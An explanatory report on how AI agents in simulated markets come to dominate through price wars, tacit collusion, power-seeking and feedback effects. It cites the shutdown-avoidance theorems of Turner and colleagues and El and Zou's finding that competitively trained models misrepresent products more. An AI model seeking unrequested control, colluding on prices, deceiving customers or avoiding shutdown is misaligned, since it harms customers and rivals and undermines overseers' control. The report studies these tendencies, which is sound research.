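# How autonomous AI agents come to dominate simulated economies

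## What a shared simulated economy is, and how monopoly is measured in it

A shared simulated economy is a software environment in which several AI agents share customers, resources or land, so each agent's actions change what the others can do. An AI agent here is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers build these environments to study how automated buyers and sellers interact. In some of these environments, one agent, or a few acting in parallel, came to control prices, supplies or land, although no designer had asked them to.

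Three hypothetical agents, A, B and C, each run a vending machine in the lobby of the same office building. The layout is close to that of Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which language models run competing businesses. A bottle of water costs each agent $1. All three charge $2, and the 300 people who buy water each day split evenly, so each agent makes a daily profit of $100. One morning A drops its price to $1.50. If 240 people now buy from A and 30 from each of the others, A makes $120 despite the thinner margin, while B and C make $30 each. A has made twice as much as its two rivals combined, and it can spend the money on stock or further price cuts.

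### The parts of the economy

The state is everything the simulation must store to continue the next day: each agent's cash and stock, the posted prices, and the number of customers. An action is anything an agent may do in its turn, here setting a price and ordering stock. The reward is the number each agent tries to maximize, here profit. The shared resource is the day's 300 purchases, since a customer who has bought water from A doesn't need a bottle from B. The transition rule takes the current state and all three agents' actions and produces the next state, sometimes with an element of chance.

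Game theorists call this arrangement a stochastic game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how programs learn from rewards, credits the idea to Shapley in 1953. In symbols the transition rule is a probability distribution,

P(next state | present state, action of A, action of B, action of C).

A simulated economy is usually called a Markov game when its next state depends only on the present state and the agents' current actions. Because all the agents' actions are applied at once, the problem differs from ordinary planning. A cannot work out what a price of $1.50 will earn without guessing what B and C will charge. Each agent usually aims to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, averaged over chance. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a dollar next month counts relative to a dollar today.

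An economy's state includes prices and quantities, but *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes each agent's private holdings, its beliefs about the others, and the rules in force, such as who may trade and what each participant must disclose. In the lobby, the rule that any agent may change its price at any hour is part of the state, just as A's cash is, and a designer could have written a different rule.

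### What each agent knows

Two different kinds of program serve as agents. A learning agent starts without a strategy and develops one by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained such agents to gather apples on a simulated map. Each agent receives a small window of pixels and a reward for the apples it collects. It isn't told that apples grow back faster where other apples remain, or that a patch picked bare stays bare until the game resets. It estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally takes a random one, and updates its estimates based on the results. The agents wandered at first, but after roughly 900 practice games they harvested so quickly that they stripped the map.

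A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, memory and a goal, which is stated in a sentence of its prompt. In the four-seller pricing experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the prompt tells each model that it is the pricing manager of one firm and should maximise cumulative profit over the long run. It also states that there are four firms, that a unit costs 1.00 to make, that prices must lie between 0 and 5, and that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. Every round, the model receives a table of the last 20 rounds with all four prices but only its own sales and profit. The prompt does not mention undercutting or coordination, and the sellers cannot send messages or see the formula that turns prices into sales. The model answers with a price, a plan and an "insight", with the plan and insight limited to 40 words each. Each call to a language model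 is a separate computation, so those notes and the table are its whole memory. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the earlier experiment that Lee adapted, used the same kind of memory with a history of 100 rounds.

So a learning agent's experience changes the program itself, while in Lee's experiment the model stays fixed and only its input text changes. The language model also starts with what it learned in training, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that its training material includes economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave in markets. What a model brings from training affects how fast a market can tip. In the freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model agents choosing among carriers concentrated on a single carrier on the first day of every experiment, before the market had any history to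 learn from. The paper attributes this to preferences that the agents shared from the outset.

### Monopoly, cartel, territory and lock-in

In the lobby, A now sells 80 percent of the water. Whether that makes A a monopolist depends on what A can do next. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, American law distinguishes market power from monopoly power. Market power is the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow, while monopoly power is "the power to control prices or exclude competition". The difference is largely one of degree. On the first morning, A holds its share only because it charges less, and its customers are better off. If B and C run out of cash and cannot restock, and A then charges $3 to people who cannot buy water elsewhere, A controls the price and has a monopoly.

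A cartel does not need a dominant seller. Suppose the three agents agree to charge $3 and each keeps a third of the customers. If they instead reached $3 by watching one another's prices, without any agreement or messages, economists would call it tacit collusion. Customers pay the same in both cases, but antitrust law generally treats collusion as illegal only if there is an agreement. A cartel may also divide up products instead of fixing a price, and sellers can arrive at this division tacitly too. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) test for this pattern in markets with two firms and two goods, where each firm can come to dominate one good. Each good then has a monopolist, even though the two firms may be the same size.

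Control of territory means control of access to a place or a stock of resources, and it may not involve prices. An agent that holds the only corner of the lobby with a power socket can shut the others out without selling any bottles. On Perolat and colleagues' map, an agent that alone could temporarily remove others kept a patch of apples to itself.

A state is locked in when it persists because each participant would find it hard to leave, even if another state would be better. If the office workers have all stored their payment cards with A, they may stay with A at $3 when B returns at $2. Monopolies, cartels and territories can all lock in or dissolve, and a dominant share is weak evidence of which will happen. In the freight market, for example, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* reports that a limit on each carrier's capacity spread the excess demand over other carriers within days.

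### The competitive benchmark

In pricing experiments, researchers generally judge whether a price is too high by comparing it with the price at the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. The participants may all do better under a different set of strategies.

In Lee's market, with four identical sellers and a unit cost of 1.00, the Nash price is 1.33 and each seller earns about 0.08 per round. If the four priced as one monopolist would, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. The monopoly price is not an equilibrium of a single round, because a seller that cuts to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round and leaves its rivals with 0.08 each. The Nash price is above cost because the products differ a little and some buyers will pay extra for the one they prefer. "Above the competitive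 level" therefore means above 1.33 here, and a seller charging 1.30 earns a margin that would not count as collusive.

### Two measures and what they miss

The commonest measure of dominance is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, the concentration index. With market shares s₁ to sₙ in percent,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

With three equal sellers, the index is 3 × 33.33² ≈ 3,333. If A holds 80 percent and the other two hold 10 percent each, it is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. If one seller has the whole market, it is 10,000. Many simulation papers write shares as fractions, so these results appear as 0.33, 0.66 and 1.

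Squaring gives large shares extra weight, but the index also depends on how shares are measured and where the market's boundary is drawn. Measured in bottles, A has 80 percent of the lobby's sales. Macheel (2024), an explainer on the index, gives revenue as the usual basis. By revenue, A takes $360 of $480, or 75 percent, and the index for the same day's trade falls to about 5,940. The market's boundary matters even more. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives the example of an industry made up of ten separate markets, each with a different monopolist, in which the three largest firms hold only 30 percent of the industry. If the ten markets are of equal size, the HHI is 1,000 for the whole industry but 10,000 in each market.

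Official thresholds for market concentration do not carry over to small simulations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, but the index for a market with three sellers is always at least 3,333. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting how far the index is above its value at the Nash equilibrium, as a proportion of that value. If the lobby's equilibrium is an even split among three sellers, an index of 6,600 is nearly double the equilibrium value, an excess of 0.98.

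A more serious gap, at least for studying pricing agents, is that the HHI does not include prices. Lee's four identical sellers produce an index of 2,500 whether they compete at 1.33 or all charge the monopoly price, so the index cannot distinguish a perfect cartel of equals from competition among them. The opposite error is also possible because, as the OECD notes, a high index may only mean that an efficient firm has won customers fairly. The index also does not account for a firm that is about to enter the market.

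The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the agents themselves, usually in wealth or accumulated reward. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) gives it in the standard form. For n agents with holdings x₁ to xₙ and mean holding m,

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) ÷ (2n²m).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents have equal holdings. For three agents with holdings of 80, 10 and 10, it is 280 ÷ 600, or 0.47. If one of the three owns everything, it is 0.67. The maximum for n agents is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as the population grows. Perolat and colleagues report one minus the Gini coefficient and call it equality.

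The Gini coefficient does not account for how many competitors there are, so it is 0 for two equal sellers and for two hundred. It can also fall as a market becomes more concentrated. If B and C go bankrupt and the experimenter measures inequality only among the surviving agents, the Gini coefficient falls to 0, indicating perfect equality, even though A now has a monopoly and the HHI has risen to 10,000.

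Both figures also depend on the period they cover. If agents take turns leading the market, sales on any single day look the same as they would under a permanent leader, while sales over a month look evenly split. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) computes the HHI from shares over a moving window, which makes it easier to tell a temporary lead from a lasting one. Neither figure measures B's attainable value, which is what B could still earn from its present position. If B has 10 percent of sales, its attainable value still depends on whether it has a full warehouse or no cash.

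### What "unintended" means

An outcome is unintended here if it follows from the stated objective and the rules but the designer neither asked for nor wanted it. A's owner wrote "make a profit", and the building let every agent set its own price. Neither the objective nor the pricing rule mentions or forbids driving B and C out.

This is narrower than the common worry that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is really optimising. Hadfield and Koh reach that conclusion by comparing the reward a designer gives an agent to a contract, which can never cover every contingency. They may well be right about the agents in these experiments, but monopoly does not depend on it. An agent that pursues exactly the profit it was told to pursue can still take the whole market, because its objective included profit but not keeping the market open. The designer in the definition is the person who, in the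 simulated scenario, deploys the seller or runs the marketplace. That person's intentions are the ones that matter here, rather than those of the economist who sets up a pricing experiment, who often expects collusion and is looking for it.

### How small the simulations are

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026; a different Lee from the author of the pricing experiment) proposes four properties that a population of agents needs before it counts as a society: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction for collective patterns to form. Lee, Bu and colleagues think economic simulations do well on objectives but poorly on scale and sustained interaction. Many have two agents and a fixed protocol for what each may do and when. This judgement rests on only a handful of economic studies. Han and colleagues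 sorted 737 papers on simulated economies with the help of language models, and they also found that in most, the rules of the economic environment never change in response to what the agents do.

The small number of sellers probably makes collusion look easier than it would be in a crowded market, since collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, in both theory and experiments with human subjects. The fixed protocol has the opposite effect, because an agent that can only set a price cannot buy up a rival's supplier, sign an exclusive contract or put a second machine by the lifts, and the experiment will not show whether it would have tried.

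## Why agents told to make money seek control nobody asked for

Hadfield and Koh quote an example of the general instructions AI agents may receive, from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It sets a target and a deadline but does not mention other sellers. An instruction like this can lead an agent towards control of a market for two reasons. First, harming other participants does not lower the agent's reward, so it has no reason to avoid harming them. Second, resources and control help with almost any goal, including making money, so the agent has a reason to acquire them. Indifference to rivals would not produce a monopoly by itself, because an agent that gained nothing from their closing would not spend anything to make them close.

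Both reasons apply in the lobby, where A, B and C each make $100 a day selling water at $2 a bottle. Suppose A cuts its price to $1, which is what each bottle costs it, and takes every customer. B and C still have rent to pay, and after ten days they close. A then charges $3, and all 300 people keep buying. A earns nothing for the first ten days and $600 a day after that. Over N days, A makes 600(N − 10) dollars, compared with 100N if it had stayed at $2, so the price war is more profitable if the simulation runs for more than 12 days.

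Once A is alone, it makes $500 a day more than before. B and C together make $200 less, and the customers pay $300 more. A's whole gain comes from B, C and the customers, and A's reward doesn't count their losses.

### Harm that costs the agent nothing

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Some of these costs come from ordinary competition rather than a fault in the market. B also loses money when A sells better water, so a designer who wanted A to avoid all harm to rivals would be asking it not to compete. But if A's reward equals its profit, it gets the same reward for the same profit whether it won its customers on price or left them with nobody else to buy from.

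*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models the problem mathematically. The designer cares about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. If the agent keeps improving its score and eventually settles in one state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute, put the freed resources into one that counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. This result depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. They do in the lobby, since B stays in business only by serving customers A could have served.

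In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models trained only to win over an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in simulated contests for customers, voters and social media users. In the sales contest, the model read a product description from Amazon's electronics listings and wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each a copy of GPT-4o-mini with its own persona, commented on the pitches and chose one. Under one method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the pitch most customers preferred. Under a second, text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. Training used 1,024 products, and testing used a different 1,024.

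El and Zou then set the trained models against the untrained originals. They also had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for harmful content, such as claims in a pitch that misrepresented the product. The results for text feedback were:

| Contest | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Problem checked | Messages with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% |
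| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but the training signal depended only on what the audience chose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description named no material. The harm from this claim falls on customers who believe it, so it is an externality in the same sense as B's lost business. El and Zou note that the public usually bears such harms, while the organisation that deploys the model may be held responsible for them only if it is found legally liable.

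The size of the effect varies widely. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14 percent in relative terms, or about three more pitches in a thousand. Qwen's rose by 40 percent, although it hardly won any more sales. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 6.3 comes from rejection fine-tuning and measures how far the win rate exceeded 50 percent, not sales volume. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent in that run. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Human participants preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

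The experiment is good evidence that training on a competitive reward can weaken something the reward leaves out. It provides no evidence about monopoly, because each contest ends with a choice between two messages and the winner takes no cash, stock or customers into the next one. An older test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023, doesn't provide any either. It scores agents in text adventure games for power-seeking and harm as well as for points, but the agents play through a written story with no competing firm to shut out. The conduct of Claude models in business simulations, which a later section covers, is more relevant to monopoly.

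### Control as a means to almost any end

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that certain instrumental goals would help with so many different final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and acquiring resources is a standard example. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a similar claim for reinforcement learning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

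They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For one goal, that ability is the attainable value of the agent's position, and power is the average of this over many possible goals. In symbols, for a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn at random, V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could earn from s under R, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that part of the total. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

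Suppose A can choose whether to lease the only storeroom in the building. Without it, the business can settle into only one end state, selling water from the machine it has. With it, A can settle into one of three others: selling hot lunches, groceries or umbrellas. Nobody knows A's reward function, so each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Assume also that A is patient, so only the end state matters.

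Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them require the storeroom, so leasing is the best action three times in four. After leasing, A's POWER is the expected highest of three draws, which is 3/4. Without the storeroom, it is the expected value of a single draw, which is 1/2. POWER is an expected reward, not a probability, so it depends on the reward scale. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, POWER after leasing would be 7.5, but leasing would still be best three times in four.

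Patience matters here because if γ is 0, A's choice depends only on the reward of the next state. Leasing leads to one next state and declining to another, so each is equally likely to be better, and the end states beyond them make no difference.

The general theorem requires a symmetry rather than independent draws. The futures open after one action must contain a copy of the futures open after the other. This holds if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future on the smaller side into a future on the larger side. In the storeroom example, swapping "water" with "hot lunches" is enough. If a reward function makes declining the best action, swapping the rewards of hot lunches and water makes leasing best. Each reward function that favours declining thus has a partner that favours leasing, so among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards over the states, at least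 as many favour leasing as favour declining. The theorem also requires that the agent have no third action that leads into either group of states.

Exact copies of whole futures are uncommon, so Turner and colleagues prove a second version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. This version requires only the states or cycles in which the agent can settle to match, a condition that many more environments meet. A state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, offers only one way to settle. If the agent could otherwise settle in several places, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Bankruptcy is also such a state in a simulation that does not let a bankrupt seller start again.

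Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Frank Knight, who observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly gains gives a firm a powerful incentive to keep expanding. They suggest that slow communication and most people's dislike of work have helped hold human firms back, and neither limit needs to apply to AI agents.

### How much the theorem predicts

A seller's goal, set in its prompt, is profit, so whether the storeroom is worth leasing depends on the rent and the extra sales, just as the price war depended on the number of days. Knowing that most shuffled versions of the reward would favour leasing adds little to that calculation, because the seller's reward was not drawn at random. The theorem is more useful when an agent has aims after training that nobody can fully describe, since it still gives a reason to expect the agent to prefer keeping its options open.

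The result still has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues point out. Their proofs cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and a seller usually cannot see its rivals' cash. The claim about "most" reward functions also counts every shuffled reward function equally, whereas designers try to pick a good one. Turner and colleagues answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

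Seeking POWER is not always optimal, either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of the reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. POWER is also calculated as if the agent followed the best possible policy, even if it could never find that policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery. They therefore add a variant based on the best policy the agent knows. In an environment with five end states and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 0.50, one that can reach three of the end states scores 0.75, and one that can reach all five scores 0.83.

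Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its settings can change which outcome it chooses. Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death is worth the most in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. In general, if n separate changes turn a choice from the smaller group of outcomes into one from the larger group, at least n times as many settings favour the larger group. In the storeroom example, the ratio is at least three to one in favour of leasing, whereas the 2019 theorem guaranteed only that leasing would not be in the minority.

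The wider result covers many kinds of program, including some that no one would describe as seeking anything. For example, a program that picks one of the four end states at random is retargetable by this definition, and it ends up with the storeroom three times in four. The result does not cover a program that always makes the same choice. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because developers can direct a useful method at many different tasks. That is plausible, but developers do not choose settings at random, and counting settings cannot predict which ones they will choose. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a reward shapes a program during training but does not ensure that the program will pursue the reward itself.

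The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and by the theorem most reward functions then favour going in and staying there. The same objection applies to the lobby. Suppose the simulation records the colour of A's water machine, and A can choose among five colours if it does without the storeroom. That choice now leads to five end states and leasing to three, so with independent draws leasing is best only three times in eight, even though the business itself has not changed.

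A defender can accept the result about Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by giving every agent its own Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would value five colours of machine about equally, so they shouldn't count as five options. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that anyone who makes it gives up the counting argument, because the conclusion now depends on what the agent values. I would not expect a defender to mind this much for business agents, because end states in a simulated economy differ in cash, stock and access to customers, which matter to a seller whatever it sells. But the case for expecting control then depends on the payoffs of the particular market.

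In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions whether it is rational to pursue something just because it would be useful to have. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

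Gallow then asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He gives every possible outcome an independent value from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In a one-off decision between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. The figure of three in four is higher only because A can choose a business after leasing the storeroom. A picks the business it likes best, so it gets the highest of three draws. If chance picked the business instead, A would get the average of three draws, which is as likely to be below a single draw as above it.

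Gallow agrees that randomly chosen desires favour actions that leave more choices for later, and finds that they also favour actions that leave less to chance and actions that preserve the agent's present desires. He finds no bias towards survival or resources as such, and concludes that the three biases are at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said critics should object to how he spread probability over possible desires, and he asked which distribution they would use instead. For a seller, the obvious choice is one weighted toward profit, since its instructions concern profit and money is useful in nearly all the plans it might form. With that change, we should again expect the agent to seek resources, though Gallow's point about costs still holds. In the lobby, for example, A's price war loses money if the run ends on day 11. Suleyman's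 instruction also has a stopping point, since an agent that already has its $1 million gains nothing by that measure from owning the market. Lee's pricing prompt has no stopping point, since the goal is the highest cumulative profit over a game of unknown length.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but argues that it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If this carries over to markets, the thesis should predict best in small simulations, because a seller with two rivals in one lobby is much closer to total control than any firm in a large economy.

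### When one agent's gain is another's loss

None of these results shows that an agent gains control by taking it from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources in ways that leave other agents worse off, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER reduces other agents' power.

In the lobby, whether A's lease limits B depends on the number of storerooms. If the building has three for rent, the lease doesn't change B's options. If it has only one, the lease reduces the number of end states B can reach from four to one. For a patient B with random rewards, POWER then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even if A did not intend this or know that B existed.

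The 300 daily purchases are also a fixed resource if the number of buyers stays the same. If a lower price or a better machine brings in people who used to drink from the tap, A can grow without taking anything from the others. A simulation in which demand never grows therefore makes rivalry look harsher than it would be in a growing market.

The way agents are scored can have the same effect when no resource is fixed. Suppose A, B and C each make $100 a day, and A can spend $30 on something that costs the others $40 each, such as a false complaint to the building's manager. The complaint leaves A with $70 and the others with $60, so A loses if its reward is profit but gains if its reward depends on finishing first. A reward based on rank therefore gives A a reason to pay to harm its rivals even when the harm brings in no money, which a reward based on profit does not. An instruction to "beat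 the competition" can turn a profit objective into a rank objective. Penalties for reducing other agents' options, discussed in a later section, would have to outweigh the incentive to harm rivals as well as the profit from control.

It is hard to tell how much competitive behaviour in experiments comes from the agents and how much from the set-up. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a conceptual paper on alignment, cites a 2022 study by Harris and Suo in which agents became competitive although no one had deliberately programmed them to compete. Researchers have treated that result as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. *SupraAD* objects that studies of this type may create conditions in which one agent can gain only if another loses. The objection is reasonable, and an experimenter could test it by rerunning the same agents with a second storeroom,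 or with a score based on profit instead of rank. If the agents still shut each other out when they gain nothing by it, the set-up doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

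## How small early leads grow into dominance

One seller can come to dominate a market even when no agent seeks control and all of them are equally good at selling. In the lobby, suppose A, B and C sell identical water at the same fixed price, and A happens to serve a few more people on the first morning. Whether A's lead fades, persists or grows depends on how past sales affect future sales. Mathematicians and economists have solved several versions of this process exactly, so we can check whether the experiments with AI agents meet the conditions these results depend on.

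### Customers who follow earlier customers

The simplest version ignores everything about a seller except how many customers it has had. If A has made x sales so far and B has made y, the next customer goes to A with probability

x^a ÷ (x^a + y^a).

This is an urn model, or balls-in-bins process, in which each bin stands for a seller and each ball for a customer. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) credits this form to Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, who proposed it as a model of competing products. The exponent *a* sets how strongly customers follow one another. If each newcomer asks one random earlier buyer and goes to the same seller, *a* is 1. If each newcomer asks random pairs of earlier buyers until a pair agrees, then follows that pair, *a* is 2.

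Suppose A has made 80 sales and B has made 20. The chance that the next customer chooses A is 67 percent if a is 0.5, 80 percent if a is 1, and 94 percent if a is 2. The leader attracts less than its present share of new customers when a is below 1, so the shares even out over time, but it attracts more when a is above 1, and its lead tends to grow.

When a is exactly 1, the leader's share of new customers equals its present share on average, so its share has no tendency to rise or fall. The share still changes by chance, but each sale changes it less than earlier ones did. When A and B have one sale each, the next customer changes A's share from 50 percent to either 67 or 33. When they have 500 each, the next customer changes it by about 0.05 of a point. The share therefore settles at a value that depends mostly on the first few customers. If both sellers start with one sale, every final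 share is equally likely, so in one market out of five, one of two identical sellers ends up with more than 90 percent.

When a is above 1, one seller eventually gets every new customer. Oliveira sketches a short proof that treats each seller as if it were alone. A seller with j past sales waits an exponentially distributed time for its next customer, averaging 1/j^a minutes. The chance that A's next customer arrives before B's is then exactly the urn's probability, so merging the two streams of customers reproduces the urn. With a = 2, a seller's average total wait is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65 minutes, so the seller would serve infinitely many customers in a finite time.

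The two sellers' finishing times are random, and the chance of a tie is zero. Suppose A's stream finishes after 1.3 minutes and B's would finish after 2. At 1.3 minutes, A has served infinitely many customers and B perhaps four. Every customer in the urn arrives before that moment, so B never gets a fifth. With a = 1, the waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, so neither stream finishes and both sellers keep gaining customers.

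The same sum determines whether monopoly occurs under other forms of feedback. Let F(j) be the weight customers give to a seller with j past sales. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves that monopoly is certain if the sum of 1/F(j) is finite and has probability zero otherwise.

Even when monopoly is certain, it can take a very long time to appear. With two sellers, Oliveira shows that the probability that the loser gets more than n customers falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − a). With a = 2, the loser is ten times less likely to get 10,000 customers than 1,000, but with a = 1.1, it is only about a fifth less likely. A simulation that stops after a few thousand purchases may therefore show two sellers still winning customers in a market that would eventually have one. Once a large market has a clear leader, though, the lead is very stable, and a seller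 with 52 percent of past sales will very probably never fall back to 51 percent.

*A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) points out that real monopolies are usually weaker than those in the urn model, and there is often more than one very large participant. The urn model has no capacity limits like those in the freight market, and a losing seller in the model cannot cut its price.

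### Payoffs that rise with the number of users

The urn doesn't explain why customers follow one another. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which each customer chooses what is best for itself, and the market still ends up with one product. He had already worked through it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

Suppose A and B each offer the office workers a payment app, and each app works better the more people use it. Workers arrive one at a time, choose an app and keep it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A's app, and the other half, type S, prefer B's. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of users so far, the payoffs are:

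| Worker | Payoff from A's app | Payoff from B's app | Example: A's app | Example: B's app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B | 10 + 2n_A | 3 + 2n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B | 1 + 2n_A | 12 + 2n_B |

The first term in each payoff is the worker's own taste, and r and s are the value each type puts on one more existing user.

At first each worker follows its own taste, so an R-worker adds one to A's lead and an S-worker subtracts one. Either type is equally likely to arrive next, so the lead moves up or down like a tally of coin tosses. But if B gets four users ahead, an R-worker would receive 11 + 2n_A from B's app and only 10 + 2n_A from A's, so it switches to B. From then on both types choose B, and each new user makes B's app more attractive. Likewise, an S-worker switches to A once A is six users ahead. In general, R-workers switch when B's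 lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, and S-workers switch when A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s.

These two leads are absorbing barriers, since a random walk that reaches either one never comes back. The walk is certain to reach one eventually, after 24 workers on average in this example. A's app wins with probability 4/10, because B needs a lead of four and A needs six. (The online summary *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* prints this formula with the two outcomes swapped, which would give A no chance of winning when it had already reached its barrier.) Someone who knows every payoff in the table can predict that one app will take the market, but must also know the order in which the workers arrive to predict which one.

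Arthur compares this with markets in which popularity has no effect on payoffs or reduces them. If r and s are 0, each worker follows its own taste. After 10,000 workers, the typical lead is about 100 users, or 1 percent of the market, so the shares approach an even split. If r and s are negative, as when a popular product uses up a scarce input, workers move to whichever app is behind, and the lead stays within fixed limits.

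The winner need not be the better product. Suppose all the workers are alike and get 10 + n_A from A's app and 3 + 5n_B from B's. The first worker chooses A, and so does everyone after it. If they had all chosen B instead, everyone after the first two would have been better off. One of Arthur's historical examples is the direction of clock hands, where neither direction has an obvious advantage. The hands of the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral turned anticlockwise, but that convention disappeared after about 1550.

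Monopoly in this model depends on benefits that keep growing with the number of users. Arthur notes that if these benefits level off, the market gradually comes to resemble one with constant payoffs, and the two technologies can share it. He also assumes that nobody owns or prices the technologies. A seller that set its own price could offer the next few workers a discount before its rival reached the barrier, so the model fits sellers with fixed prices better than the pricing agents in this report.

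### Fair bets that end with one owner

In the yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002, agents trade directly with each other. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) suggests thinking of each trade as one in which somebody has paid slightly too much or too little. A fair coin decides which side gains, so neither has an advantage in any single trade. The amount gained is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth.

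Agents A and B start with $100 each and bet on coin flips, with the stake set at one fifth of the poorer agent's wealth. A wins the first flip and takes $20, so A has $120 and B has $80. The next stake is $16. If B wins that flip, A has $104 and B has $96. Each has won once, but A is ahead because it won when the stake was larger. If A had won twice before losing twice, it would have finished with $107.84.

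The stake shrinks with the poorer agent's wealth, so B finds it hard to recover. While B is the poorer agent, a win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so one of each leaves it with 96 percent of what it had. If B stays behind for 100 flips and wins exactly half of them, it keeps only 13 percent of the wealth it started with. B's average wealth over all possible sequences of flips doesn't fall, because a few long winning streaks offset the many sequences in which it declines. The richer agent risks a smaller fraction of its wealth in each trade. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) identifies this as a hidden bias toward the wealthy, who can lose more often and still keep their position.

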